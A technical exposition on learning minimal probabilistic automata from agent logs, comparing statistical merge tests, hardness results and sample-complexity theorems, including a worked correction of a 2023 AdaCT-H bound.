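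Comparing whole futures also takes more data when differences appear late. Suppose two states behave alike except after an event that occurs 10% of the time, when the probability of some next symbol differs by 0.3. Comparing next symbols after that event takes 82 occurrences of it, or about 820 visits to each state. If we compare whole futures from the states themselves, the gap shrinks to 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and detecting it takes about 8,200 visits to each state. Carrasco and colleagues, in their work on trees, compared conditional probabilities instead of the probabilities of whole futures for a similar reason, to improve convergence.

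### Unbalanced counts

Borja Balle and co-authors designed a test for data streams that reverses ALERGIA's default by requiring evidence of similarity before a merge. It computes an upper confidence limit for the prefix distance between two states and treats them as alike only when the limit is below an assumed μ. Two states with little data stay undecided. This rule is more careful in principle, but it did badly when Baumgartner and Verwer tried it on PAutomaC, and they traced the failure to the width of the confidence interval.

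The interval's width depends on a logarithm that grows with the total number of visits, divided by a pooled sample size that levels off at the smaller of the two counts. If one state keeps gaining visits and the other does not, the interval eventually widens, even though more data has been logged. In one PAutomaC problem, two states with about 8,000 and 11,000 visits had a confidence term of 0.2, while another pair, with about 25,000 and 950 visits, had a term of 0.45. The estimated distance was very small in both cases, so the confidence term made up almost all of the limit. One of the two settings used μ = 0.4, under which a pair with a term of 0.45 could never count as alike because the term alone exceeds μ.

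Some widening is unavoidable because 950 visits limit the precision of any comparison. ALERGIA's threshold at α = 0.05 also nearly doubles between the two pairs, from 0.028 to 0.053. The logarithm was about 42 for both pairs, so its growth explains little of the increase here. On these counts, the test differs from ALERGIA's mainly in the overall width of its interval, which for the unbalanced pair is more than eight times ALERGIA's threshold.

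Baumgartner and Verwer replaced the test with ALERGIA's. The learned models fitted much better, about as well as those from ALERGIA itself, and learning was faster because ALERGIA's test needs no resampling. The change also restored the old default of merging when evidence is lacking.

### Hundreds of comparisons for one merge

Verwer and Hammerschmidt note that one merge can force hundreds of others, each with its own test. If every test has a 1% chance of wrongly finding a difference, the probability of at least one such error in 200 tests is 87%, and a single error cancels the whole merge. ALERGIA can therefore fail to merge equivalent histories that have many well-visited successors. In the same log, it can also merge rare histories that differ.

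The usual correction divides a total error allowance, δ, among all the comparisons. A machine with n states and |Σ| symbols has at most n|Σ| candidates for merging, each compared with at most n states. Baumgartner and Verwer allow each comparison an error of δ/(2n²|Σ|²), which keeps the total below δ.

The edit-test-submit agent has two states and three symbols, counting submission. With δ = 0.05, the allowance for each pair is about 0.0007. Using this as α moves the crossover for "edit" and "test" from 170 episodes to about 365. For a machine with 20 states and 40 symbols, the allowance is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, and every comparison needs nearly five times as many visits as at α = 0.05. This increase is moderate for a more than million-fold reduction in α, but in a log of fixed size the smaller α makes false merges more likely.

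A fixed α also fails in the long run, because larger logs contain more distinct histories and so require more tests. Carrasco and colleagues reduce α as the number of examples N grows. They prove that if the sum of N·α over all N is finite, then with probability one, the comparisons needed to find the machine's structure produce errors for only finitely many values of N. Setting α = 1/N³ satisfies this condition, and the threshold still falls to zero for histories that keep gaining visits. The theorem guarantees the right structure eventually, but it does not give the number of examples after which the errors end.

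### Judging the whole merge at once

Another way to avoid hundreds of separate tests is to measure how much the entire merge worsens the machine's fit to the log. The usual measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the sum of the log probabilities that the machine assigns to the logged episodes. A merge leaves fewer probabilities to adjust, so it cannot raise the log-likelihood.

The likelihood-ratio test doubles this loss:

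G = 2 (ln L_before − ln L_after)

If the merged states are equivalent, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the merge removes transitions. The test allows the merge if the probability of a G at least this large under this distribution is above α.

In 100 episodes, the expected counts of edits, tests and submissions are 36, 24 and 0 after "edit", and 20, 8 and 12 after "test". Merging the two histories gives 56, 32 and 12. This lowers the log-likelihood by 12.8, so G is 25.6. With two degrees of freedom, equivalent histories would produce a value this large about three times in a million. So the likelihood-ratio test easily separates the two histories in a log where ALERGIA merges them.

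The two tests differ because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible p, including p = 0.5, where frequencies vary most. The likelihood ratio uses the observed frequencies, and sixty visits without a submission would be very unusual if the true rate were near 0.3.

Adding everything into one statistic can hide a real difference among many matches. Suppose the merge above also forced other merges that removed 198 more transitions, and the states in those merges differed only by chance. These would add about 198 to G, for a total of about 224 on 200 degrees of freedom. A total at least that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time, so the test would allow the merge. The chi-squared approximation is also poor for small counts. Verwer and Hammerschmidt warn that the test can behave incorrectly when a merge includes many infrequent states. FlexFringe can leave these states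 out of the calculation, but it still merges them without any check.

Akaike's information criterion (AIC) replaces the significance level with a fixed penalty per transition. It accepts a merge if the log-likelihood falls by less than the number of transitions saved. In the example, the loss is 12.8 and the saving is 2, so AIC keeps the histories separate. There is no α to choose, but the rate of false splits does not fall as the log grows. When two histories are equivalent and merging them saves two transitions, AIC rejects the merge about 13.5% of the time, whether the log has a thousand episodes or a million. The rate does fall under criteria whose penalty increases with the size of the log, such as the Bayesian information criterion.

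*Probabilistic DFA Inference Using Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Minimality* (Thollard, Dupont and de la Higuera, 2000) presents MDI, an algorithm that uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. MDI divides the increase in divergence between the log and the machine that a merge causes by the reduction in the machine's size, and allows the merge if the result is below a parameter α. Thollard and colleagues report that MDI significantly outperforms ALERGIA. FlexFringe uses an approximation, because calculating the exact divergence for every possible merge would take too long.

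MDI's α is a limit on the increase in divergence per transition saved, not an error probability. In the example, the increase is the loss in log-likelihood per episode, 0.128, or 0.064 for each of the two transitions saved. This ratio stays about the same however many episodes there are, so with α = 0.1 MDI would merge "edit" and "test" even with unlimited data. When two histories are equivalent and differ only by chance, merging them increases the divergence by about 1/(2N) per transition saved in a log of N episodes. A good α lies above that level and below the increase per transition from merging the histories with the smallest real difference, so it depends on the size of the log and on the agent's behaviour, which the user does not yet know.

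The table below applies each criterion to "edit" and "test" alone, using expected counts and ignoring the merges that would follow.

| Criterion | Allows the merge if | Separates "edit" from "test" from about |
|---|---|---|
| ALERGIA, α = 0.05 | every gap in frequency is below the threshold | 170 episodes |
| Likelihood ratio, α = 0.05 | chance could plausibly explain the total loss of fit | 24 episodes |
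| AIC | the loss in log-likelihood is less than the number of transitions saved | 16 episodes |
| MDI | the loss per episode and transition saved is below α | any number if α is below 0.064, otherwise never |

The figures for the likelihood ratio and AIC are rough because 24 episodes contain only about three submissions after "test".

### When the results of the tests conflict

Closeness and statistical tests do not divide histories into classes, because one history can be close to two others that are not close to each other. Dengler, Apel and Hermanns (2025, *Automata Learning*) point this out in a study of systems with random delays. For example, suppose three histories have 400 visits each, and the agent submits after 20%, 30% and 40% of them. ALERGIA's threshold for the difference between two proportions is 0.136 at α = 0.05. The 30% history passes the test with each of the others because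 the difference is 0.10, but the 20% and 40% histories differ by 0.20 and fail.

In state merging, the order of the merges resolves the conflict. If the middle history joins the first, the merged state has a submission rate of 25% over 800 visits. The gap between that rate and the third history's is 0.15, which exceeds the threshold of 0.116 for this comparison, so the third stays separate. If the middle history joins the third instead, the first stays separate. Both orders produce a machine with two states, but the machines group the histories differently, even though the log and the test are the same.

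## Is the machine that merging returns the smallest one?

Not always. State merging stops when the test allows no further merge, but a different order of merges might have led to a smaller machine. Even the smallest machine that fits a log can differ from the minimal machine of the agent that produced it. Someone who calls a learned machine minimal may mean any of the following:

- It is fully merged, so the test rejects every merge that is left.
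- It is the smallest consistent machine, so no machine with fewer states fits the log.
- It is the minimal machine of the agent, with one state per class of equivalent histories.

For labelled strings, a machine fits the data if it accepts every string labelled "accept" and rejects every string labelled "reject". A log with counts needs a stricter criterion than giving every logged episode some probability, because even a one-state machine can do that. In the example below, a machine fits if every pair of logged histories that share a state passes ALERGIA's test at α = 0.05.

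### An example with three different sizes

Suppose a support agent receives one ticket per episode, of type A, B, C or D. It answers or escalates the ticket, and the episode ends. The log has 1,800 episodes, and its frequencies happen to match the agent's true probabilities.

| Ticket | Visits | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20% |
| B | 500 | 30% |
| C | 500 | 38% |
| D | 400 | 48% |

State merging handles B and C early because they have the most visits. Their gap of 0.08 is below the threshold of 0.12, so they merge into a state where the agent answers 34% of tickets. A and D each differ from this state by 0.14, which is above the threshold of 0.11 for that comparison, so both stay separate. Merging A with B and C with D would also have passed the test and left two groups instead of three.

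| Machine | Groups of tickets | States, with start and end |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest consistent machine | AB, CD | 4 |
| Result of state merging | A, BC, D | 5 |
| Minimal machine of the agent | A, B, C, D | 6 |

The four-state and five-state machines are both fully merged. Neither is the agent's own machine, because the log is too short to distinguish A from B or C from D.

The same thing happens with labelled strings. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026) uses a four-state automaton that accepts strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. A machine that only has to accept those strings and reject all strings of odd length needs just two states, one for even length and one for odd. When the labels contain no errors, the smallest consistent machine is never larger than the true one, since the true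 machine also fits. With frequencies, the smallest consistent machine can be larger, because a test may reject the true machine by chance.

### Why the smallest consistent machine is hard to find

In 1978, E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin each showed that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a set of accepted and rejected strings is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Gold's proof concerned a type of Mealy machine, and *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (2022) gives a new proof for ordinary automata with two symbols.

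*Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) reviews a simpler proof that uses graph colouring. Deciding whether the nodes of a graph can be coloured with K colours so that connected nodes never share one is an NP-complete problem. The proof turns every node and every edge into a symbol. For an edge between nodes u and v, it labels the string "u, edge" as accepted and "v, edge" as rejected, so the histories u and v cannot lead to the same state. The states reached after one symbol then act as colours. With one more state for the start, a consistent automaton with K + 1 states exists exactly when K colours are enough.

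State merging has the same problem. Among the tickets, A conflicts with C and D, and B conflicts with D. Two colours are enough for this graph, but if B and C share a colour, A and D each need a separate colour, which makes three.

The problem remains NP-complete even when the data show what happened at every step, as an agent's log does. Dumitru and colleagues prove this for data consisting of all prefixes of a single string over two symbols, which corresponds to watching one run of a Moore machine. Their proof also covers Mealy machines.

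Finding a machine that is nearly the smallest is also hard. Pitt and Warmuth, in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial*, show that if the smallest machine has m states, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee one with fewer than mᵏ states, for any constant k, unless P = NP. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (2014) strengthens this result, proving that it is NP-hard to get within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the minimum for any ε > 0, where n is the size of the sample. The unmerged prefix tree is already within a factor proportional to n, so hardly any improvement on it can be guaranteed in the worst case.

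Paulson and Griffin (2015), in *Minimum Probabilistic Finite State Learning Problem on Finite Data Sets*, prove that finding the smallest probabilistic machine is NP-hard when its states group histories that pass a statistical test. They also show that greedy grouping can produce more states than necessary. In their example, the history 10 passes the test with 11 (p = 0.79) and less clearly with 00 (p = 0.09), so an algorithm called CSSR groups it with 11, the better match. But after a further 0, the last two symbols of these histories are 00 and 10, which belong to different groups. CSSR therefore has to split the pair again to keep the machine deterministic, and it ends with four states, whereas grouping 10 with 00 gives a deterministic machine with three. The gap can grow with the alphabet. In the worst case they construct for ten symbols, CSSR returns 100 states when 67 are enough.

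These worst-case results mean that no fast merging algorithm is guaranteed to return the smallest machine for every log, though many logs will be easier.

### Exact search with a SAT solver

A SAT solver searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (2016) describes how Heule and Verwer use one to find the smallest automaton. They build the prefix tree and use the solver to colour its nodes with C colours, one per state. An accepting node and a rejecting node may not share a colour. If two nodes do share one, their successors on the same symbol must also share one. The search starts with a small C and adds a colour each time the solver proves that no solution exists, so the first solution is provably a smallest machine.

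The number of clauses in the formula is proportional to C² times the number of nodes. For 20 states and a tree of 50,000 nodes, that is on the order of 20 million clauses. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025) describes a way to reduce this number by replacing the tree with a smaller automaton whose states can be accepting, rejecting or unknown.

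In practice, exact search works for small machines. Laumen and colleagues tested an exact learner on 1,900 problems from random automata with 4 to 23 states. The learner chooses its own queries and uses a solver to build each hypothesis. It finished 1,805 problems within 200 seconds each, but only 54 of the 95 with 23 states. They report that Heule and Verwer's method, which receives all the data at the start, solved every problem with up to 21 states within the same limit.

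If a log contains no rejected strings, learning requires a constraint besides minimising the number of states, because the smallest automaton that accepts every logged episode has one state and accepts every string. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) fixes the number of states and looks for an automaton that accepts as few short strings as possible.

*DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2019) uses a different constraint. It cuts the agent's traces into segments of three events, then searches for the smallest automaton that contains every segment and no pair of consecutive events that is missing from the traces. The automaton is meant to guide a reinforcement-learning agent through tasks with several steps, such as collecting grass and taking it to a smith's table in a simplified Minecraft world.

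For the grass task, the best-fitting machine from the state-merging tool MINT had 49 states, while the paper's own synthesis method found one with 6. On another task, MINT's machine had 14 states and the synthesised one had 5. Other MINT settings gave machines that were too general, in extreme cases with a single state. The tasks need only 3 and 4 states, but the learned automata also describe the order in which the exploring agent met objects, including objects it didn't need. The 6-state machine is the smallest only under the constraints on segments and pairs, and a machine that had to fit longer stretches of the log might need more states.

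Jeppu, Melham and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Concise Models from Long Execution Traces*, also compared this synthesis method with MINT, using traces of hardware and software:

| Trace | Events | States: merging | States: synthesis | Time: merging | Time: synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB slot | 39 | 6 | 4 | 9 s | 15 s |
| USB device attached | 259 | 91 | 7 | 35 s | 3,615 s |
| Counter | 447 | 377 | 4 | 12 s | 99 s |
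| Serial port | 2,076 | 28 | 6 | 29 s | 137 s |

Merging was faster on all four, but on two traces of more than 20,000 events, MINT produced no model in about five hours. The synthesis took roughly an hour on each. Some of the difference in size comes from the alphabet rather than the search. The counter counts up to 128 and back, and the synthesis method replaces the individual values with rules such as "add one", which gives it a much smaller alphabet. MINT also doesn't use ALERGIA's test, so we can't use these figures to judge how far ALERGIA's machines are from the smallest.

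### Learning the true machine in the limit

Gold (1967) studied a separate question, whether a learner eventually finds the machine that produced the data. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) describes his framework, in which a learner sees one example after another and guesses after each one. The learner identifies the target in the limit if it settles on the correct answer after finitely many mistakes. It must do so for every target in the class and every order of examples.

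Gold distinguished between learning from accepted strings alone and learning from strings labelled as accepted or rejected. A learner given only accepted strings can identify every finite language but not every regular one, according to the encyclopedia article *Language identification in the limit*.

Suppose a learner can identify every finite language. We show it the string T, where T stands for a test, repeatedly until it guesses {T}, which it must eventually do because {T} could be the true language. Then we add TT until it guesses {T, TT}, then add TTT, and so on. Over time we show it every string of tests, so the data also fit the infinite language that contains them all. But the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on that language.

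The argument depends on someone withholding TT for as long as necessary, which an agent that generates its episodes at random doesn't do. If an episode has probability 0.01, the chance that it is missing from 1,000 independent episodes is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. An episode's absence from a long log is therefore evidence that the agent rarely or never produces it. With random episodes, the guarantee also changes from success on every possible sequence of examples to success with probability one.

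Carrasco and colleagues proved that ALERGIA has this kind of guarantee if α shrinks fast enough as the log grows. The minimal machine has finitely many states and transitions, so the algorithm needs only finitely many correct decisions to recover its structure. Once the log is large enough, it gets them all right, and the estimated probabilities then converge.

Paulson and Griffin note that CSSR is also correct in the limit, even though it returned too many states on their finite sequence. A limit result does not establish how long the log must be, which is the subject of finite-sample theorems. It also assumes that the agent's behaviour stays the same and that a correct finite machine exists. There may be no such machine for a log that mixes two agents, as in the example of the unrecorded coin toss.

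### Characteristic samples

RPNI, which learns from labelled strings, returns the minimal automaton if the data include a characteristic sample and contain no wrong labels. A characteristic sample is a finite set of labelled strings that is enough to determine the answer. Adding other correctly labelled strings does not change the result.

For example, suppose we label each history of the edit-test-submit agent by whether the agent may submit after it. The histories T, TE and TT are accepted, and the empty history and E are rejected. RPNI merges E with the root because both are rejected. It cannot merge T, which is accepted, with the root, so T becomes a second state. TE and TT also conflict with the root, and they merge with T. These five histories are a characteristic sample for the two-state automaton because they cover every state and transition and contain a conflict for every wrong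 merge that RPNI would try.

Gold introduced characteristic samples in 1978, the same year as his hardness result. The two results are compatible because the hard cases are samples that lack some of the necessary conflicts. The strings a sample needs depend on the automaton we are trying to learn, so we can't check a log for them in advance. Dumitru and colleagues describe an older algorithm by Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin that returns the smallest automaton if the sample labels every string up to a certain length, which we can check. With six symbols and a maximum length of ten, that would take more than 72 million strings.

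Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give a recent guarantee of the same kind. A reward machine is an automaton that remembers the parts of the history that affect an agent's reward. Their transition machine does the same for the next observation. They learn both with a version of RPNI, and prove that it returns the minimal machine if the data are "structure complete", which requires that:

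- the traces visit every state of the true machine
- the traces use every transition
- for any two logged histories that lead to different states, the data show different outputs for the same input.

The last requirement is demanding, but Wu and colleagues point out that it is sufficient, not necessary. The algorithm only needs enough conflicts to prevent the wrong merges it would otherwise make. Their method works only in deterministic environments, where a single conflicting output proves that two histories differ.

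In their experiments in a 25 × 25 grid world, the size of the reward machine depended heavily on how the data was represented. The full method found a transition machine with 7 states and a reward machine with 2, from either 1,000 or 10,000 traces. When they did not add the transition machine's state to the observations, the reward machine grew to 15 states with 10,000 traces and 218 with 1,000. It may have been larger with less data because early false merges caused later false splits.

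Which machine is minimal also depends on what it has to predict. In one of their examples, an agent gets a reward for sitting on a sofa after visiting a toilet, but needs a key to reach the toilet. The minimal reward machine has two states, one for before the visit and one for after. It predicts every reward correctly but does not record whether the agent has the key, which the agent needs to know to plan its route.

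### Why minimising the learned machine does not help

Standard minimisation algorithms take a finished automaton and join states that have exactly the same futures. They are fast and produce the smallest machine with the same behaviour as the input. However, if the learned machine describes the wrong behaviour, the minimised one will too.

Minimisation also changes little in a machine with estimated probabilities, because two estimates are rarely exactly equal. In the ticket example, minimisation leaves the five-state machine unchanged because its answer rates (20%, 34% and 48%) all differ. It would also leave the four-state and six-state machines unchanged.

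We also cannot skip merging and minimise the prefix tree directly. For the log of 20 episodes from the edit-test-submit agent, this reduces the tree from 33 nodes to 19 states, whereas the agent itself has two. Nine of the original nodes join because the agent always submitted there, and nine others have exact matches elsewhere in the tree. The result is the minimal machine for the observed frequencies, so it gives probability zero to every episode that is not in the log.

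## How many episodes guarantee the minimal machine?

Unlike limit results such as ALERGIA's, finite-sample theorems give a number of episodes that is enough to learn a machine. Most are PAC ("probably approximately correct") results. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ, and the theorem gives a number of episodes that keeps the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A theorem about learning the exact minimal machine allows no error, so the user chooses only δ.

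The number of episodes needed to learn the exact machine is roughly proportional to 1/(d_min μ²). Here d_min is the probability of the rarest state-and-symbol pair at its time step, and μ is the smallest distance between the futures of two states. A 2023 theorem replaces μ² with μ, which would require far less data when states are similar. However, its proof contains a mistake, which the same researchers reported in 2025.

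### Theorems about the learned distribution

The older theorems bound the distance between the true distribution over episodes and the learned one. Clark and Thollard proved that a state-merging algorithm can bring the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two below ε. They assume the episodes are drawn independently from a PDFA. The user must supply the alphabet, an upper bound n on the number of states, a lower bound on μ, and an upper bound L on the expected number of symbols still to come from any state.

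The bound on length is necessary because each state contributes to the divergence in proportion to the expected number of visits to it. Suppose an agent enters some state in one episode out of a million, and then repeats the same action a million times on average. A log of a thousand episodes will almost certainly not include this state, although the expected number of visits per episode is one. The divergence is infinite if the learned machine gives probability zero to an episode that can happen, so the algorithm adds an extra state to cover everything that appears too rarely in the log, and gives each symbol a small minimum probability in every state.

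Clark and Thollard wanted to show that a polynomial amount of data is enough, and the sample sizes in their proof are too large to use for planning an experiment. For the edit-test-submit agent, n = 2, L = 5, μ = 0.3, and there are two symbols besides the end of the episode. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give a sample size of about 1.7 × 10²² episodes, and the algorithm draws a new sample of that size at every step. ALERGIA's test needs about 290 episodes to separate "edit" from "test" 95% of the time.

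Palmer and Goldberg (2007), in *PAC-learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata in terms of Variation Distance*, removed the bound on length by measuring the error differently. The variation distance adds up, over all possible episodes, the absolute difference between the true and the learned probability. Improbable episodes contribute little to this sum however long they are, so the algorithm can leave out rare states. It repeatedly takes the candidate state with the most logged futures and either matches it to an existing state or makes it a new one. It stops when no candidate has at least m₀ futures, where

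m₀ = (16/μ)² · (ln(16/(δμ)) + ln(n|Σ|) + n|Σ|)

To find the structure, it needs a log whose size is the larger of these two numbers:

(8n²|Σ|²/ε²) · ln(2^(n|Σ|) · n|Σ|/δ)

4m₀n|Σ|/ε

With 10 states, 20 symbols, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the upper expression is about 4.7 billion, whatever the value of μ. At μ = 0.2, the lower one is about 10.9 billion. Much of this comes from the factor 2^(n|Σ|), which bounds the number of partial machines that the algorithm might build. The algorithm uses the same log at every step, so the proof has to cover every one of these machines. Drawing new episodes at each step would avoid the factor, but Palmer and Goldberg report that the total is about the same.

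For the edit-test-submit agent, with submission counted as a third symbol, this theorem requires about 10 million episodes. That is fifteen orders of magnitude fewer than the other theorem requires, but still far more than seem necessary for this agent.

A small variation distance does not imply that the learned machine is the minimal one. Omitting a state that only one episode in 10,000 reaches changes the distance by at most 0.0002. But Palmer and Goldberg also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned graph is part of the true machine, and the missing states and transitions have a total probability of at most ε/2. So if each transition occurs in more than a fraction ε/2 of all episodes, the algorithm has found the whole machine.

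Every such theorem has to include quantities like μ, which can be tiny even in a small machine. *Learning Stochastic Finite Automata* (2004) proves that a polynomial amount of data is not enough to identify these automata exactly. For example, two states might have submission rates of 0.3 and 0.300001. The second number is only a few digits longer, but telling the two states apart takes trillions of visits.

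### How AdaCT-H builds a machine

Balle, Castro and Gavaldà (2013) developed AdaCT, an algorithm that can learn machines with loops. Cipollone, Jonsson and colleagues (2023) adapted it to episodes of a fixed length H in *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, and called the result AdaCT-H. They study regular decision processes, which are environments whose next observation and reward depend on the history only through the state of a finite machine. For example, a robot might earn a reward for delivering an item only if someone asked for it earlier. They want to find a good policy from a log, and learning the machine is the first half of that task.

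Each step of an episode consists of an action, a reward and an observation. The action and observation together determine the next state, so a symbol here is an action-observation pair. In simplified form, the algorithm is:

```
layer 0 = {start state}, with the whole log as its futures

for t = 0, 1, ..., H:
    for each state q in layer t and each symbol s:
        create a candidate (q, s)
        its futures = the futures of q that begin with s,
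                      with that first step removed
    make the candidate with the most futures a state of layer t+1
    for each other candidate c:
        compare c with every state of layer t+1
        if c is distinct from all of them:
            make c a new state of layer t+1
        else:
            merge c into one that it is not distinct from,
            and pool their futures

return all layers and the transitions between them
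```

For example, we can pad the edit-test-submit agent's episodes with blank events after submission until they all have the same length. Layer 0 contains only the start state. The candidates for layer 1 are "edit", with 60% of the episodes, and "test", with 40%. "Edit" is more common, so it becomes a state immediately. The algorithm then compares the futures of "test" with those of "edit". If the log is large enough, it finds that they differ and creates another state for "test".

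Layer 2 has five candidates that can occur:

| History | Share of episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| edit, edit | 36% | becomes a state, as the most common |
| edit, test | 24% | distinct, becomes a state |
| test, edit | 20% | merges with "edit, test" |
| test, submit | 12% | distinct, becomes a state |
| test, test | 8% | merges with "edit, test" |

The algorithm continues in this way to the last event. No futures remain after that, so all candidates merge into a single end state.

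This procedure is simpler than the red-blue one. When AdaCT-H merges two candidates, it has not yet built the next layer, so no merge forces another. Because it compares whole futures at once, it doesn't check successors separately. It also never compares histories of different lengths, so the machine it returns has no loops.

AdaCT-H treats two sets of futures as distinct if their observed prefix distance is at least

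√(2 ln(8(ARO)^(H−t)/δ′) / m)

where A, R and O are the numbers of actions, reward values and observations, m is the size of the smaller set, and δ′ is the failure probability that the user passes to the algorithm. For two sets of equal size, this is ALERGIA's threshold with α = δ′/(4(ARO)^(H−t)). The divisor is so large because the guarantee has to hold for every possible beginning. With H − t steps left there are up to 2(ARO)^(H−t) of them, and the algorithm estimates each one's probability in both sets.

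Clark and Thollard's algorithm, like Palmer and Goldberg's, compares the distance with μ/2 instead, so the user has to know μ. AdaCT-H's threshold falls as the sets grow, and the algorithm does not need μ.

### The 2023 theorem

Cipollone and colleagues prove in their Theorem 6 that AdaCT-H, run with δ′ = δ/(2QAO), returns the transitions of the minimal machine with probability at least 1 − δ if the log contains at least

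N = 21 ln(8QAO/δ) / (d_min μ) · √(H ln(2ARO))

episodes. The quantities are:

- Q, the number of states in the minimal machine, counting all time steps
- A, O and R, the numbers of actions, observations and reward values
- H, the horizon
- d_min, the smallest positive probability, over all time steps t, that the agent is in a given state at step t and a given symbol follows
- μ, the smallest prefix distance between the futures of two states at the same time step
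- δ, the probability that the whole procedure fails.

The theorem covers only the transitions. We still have to estimate the probabilities from the counts in each state, with the usual sampling error.

Take an example with Q = 10, A = 4, O = 5, R = 2 and H = 4. The ten states could be a start state, an end state, and two states at each of the four steps between them. Let d_min = 0.005, μ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05. Then

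N = 21 × 10.37 / (0.005 × 0.2) × √(4 × 4.38) ≈ 912,000

or about 0.9 million episodes. This is much less than AdaCT's own guarantee would require. Cipollone and colleagues give the sample size for AdaCT, up to constants and logarithmic factors, as

(Q⁴A²O²H⁵ ln(1/δ)/ε²) · max(1/μ², H⁴O²A²/ε⁴)

which is about 10²¹ for the same example with ε = 0.1.

Even 0.9 million is a large number for agent logs. The UK AI Security Institute's case study covered 6,390 transcripts. A log of that size would contain about 32 visits to the rarest pair in the example. With 32 visits, the threshold at the first step is 1.27, so the test could not separate that pair from anything.

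### How the proof works

The proof has to show that every comparison gives the right answer. There are two ways to go wrong.

If two candidates are equivalent, the test finds no difference with probability at least 1 − δ′. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, as it does for ALERGIA.

If they are not equivalent, their true distance is at least μ. Suppose both have at least

M₀ = (8/μ²) · ln(8(ARO)^(H−t)/δ′)

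futures. Then chance shifts each estimate by at most μ/4, which leaves an observed distance of at least μ/2. With M₀ futures the threshold is also μ/2 or lower, so the test separates them. M₀ is four times the number of futures at which a gap of exactly μ would reach the threshold.

There are at most QAO candidates. Each can fail because it has too few visits or because its estimated probabilities are too far off. With δ′ = δ/(2QAO), the probability that any candidate fails is at most δ.

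The rest follows by induction on the layers. Suppose the algorithm has built layer t correctly. Each candidate for layer t + 1 then has the right futures, so the algorithm merges equivalent candidates and keeps the others separate. Layer t + 1 therefore gets exactly one state for each class of equivalent histories of that length.

All this depends on every candidate having at least M₀ futures, and the proof does not secure that.

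### The missing visits

The threshold gives a reason to doubt the 1/μ rate. To detect a gap of μ, the test needs about 2 ln(8(ARO)^(H−t)/δ′)/μ² futures in the smaller set. This number grows as 1/μ², so a log whose size grows only as 1/μ will be too small when μ is small enough.

In the example, this happens when μ is below about 0.06. At μ = 0.01, the theorem's bound is 18 million episodes, which give about 91,000 visits to the rarest pair. The test needs about 516,000 visits if the pair occurs at the first step, and about 295,000 if only one step remains. With 91,000 visits, the threshold is between 0.018 and 0.024, depending on the step, while the true gap is 0.01. If the rarest pair leads to a state that differs from another by only this much, the algorithm will almost always merge the two and return a machine with too few states.

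The mistake is in the step that turns a number of visits into a number of episodes. Let M be the number of visits to a pair with probability d in a log of N episodes. The natural estimate of d is M/N, and an inequality named after Sergei Bernstein limits its error to

(√(2Mℓ) + 14ℓ/3)/N, where ℓ = ln(4/δ′)

The proof requires this error to be at most d/2. It then substitutes M₀ for M and solves for N:

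N ≥ 2(√(2M₀ℓ) + 14ℓ/3)/d

M₀ is now under a square root, which is how 1/μ² becomes 1/μ. But we can't choose M independently of N, because M is about N · d. A log of this size contains only about 2√(2M₀ℓ) visits to the pair, plus a small constant, and for small μ that is far below M₀. The condition ensures that we can estimate how rare the pair is, but not that we see it often enough to compare its futures. For that we need N · d/2 ≥ M₀, so

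N ≥ 2M₀/d

which is proportional to 1/μ².

*Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, used the same step and reached the same rate. Its conference version, *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2025), reports that a new analysis uncovered the mistake, and that both the original bound and the follow-up's bound need an additional factor of √H/μ. The corrected number of episodes is therefore proportional to H/(d_min μ²), ignoring logarithmic factors.

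### What the corrected bound requires

The new proof works for any list of events that the test compares. If the list has K events, it asks for

N ≥ (ln(8QAO/δ)/d_min) · (32 ln K/μ² + 31/6)

episodes. Deb and colleagues then rewrite d_min in terms of how often the best policy visits each state, but this earlier form is easier to compare with the 2023 theorem. For the prefix distance, K is at most 2(ARO)^H, or about 5 million in the example. The result is 25.7 million episodes, 28 times the 2023 figure.

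This formula is looser than necessary because it multiplies two logarithms that are only added in M₀. Using 2M₀/d_min directly gives about 2.1 million episodes. This figure is calculated from the lemmas and is not a published theorem. The only extra assumption is that a pair with about 10,300 expected visits gets at least half of them, which is practically certain.

| Requirement in the example | μ = 0.2 | μ = 0.01 |
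|---|---|---|
| The rarest pair reaches the test's threshold | 0.26 million | 103 million |
| 2023 theorem | 0.91 million | 18 million |
| 2M₀/d_min | 2.1 million | 830 million |
| 2025 proof | 26 million | 10 billion |

The figure of 0.9 million for μ = 0.2 is therefore not a guarantee, because it gives the rarest pair about 4,560 visits and the proof requires up to 5,164. This shortfall would hardly matter in practice. With 4,560 visits the threshold is at most 0.11, about half the true gap, so the test would almost certainly be right. At μ = 0.01 the shortfall is too large for the test to work, because the 2023 figure is less than a fifth of what the test needs even to reach its threshold.

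We can also reverse the calculation to find what a given log can guarantee. With a million episodes and d_min = 0.005, the guarantee covers machines whose states differ by at least 0.29. With 10,000 episodes, the required difference is greater than one, so the guarantee covers no machine with a pair this rare.

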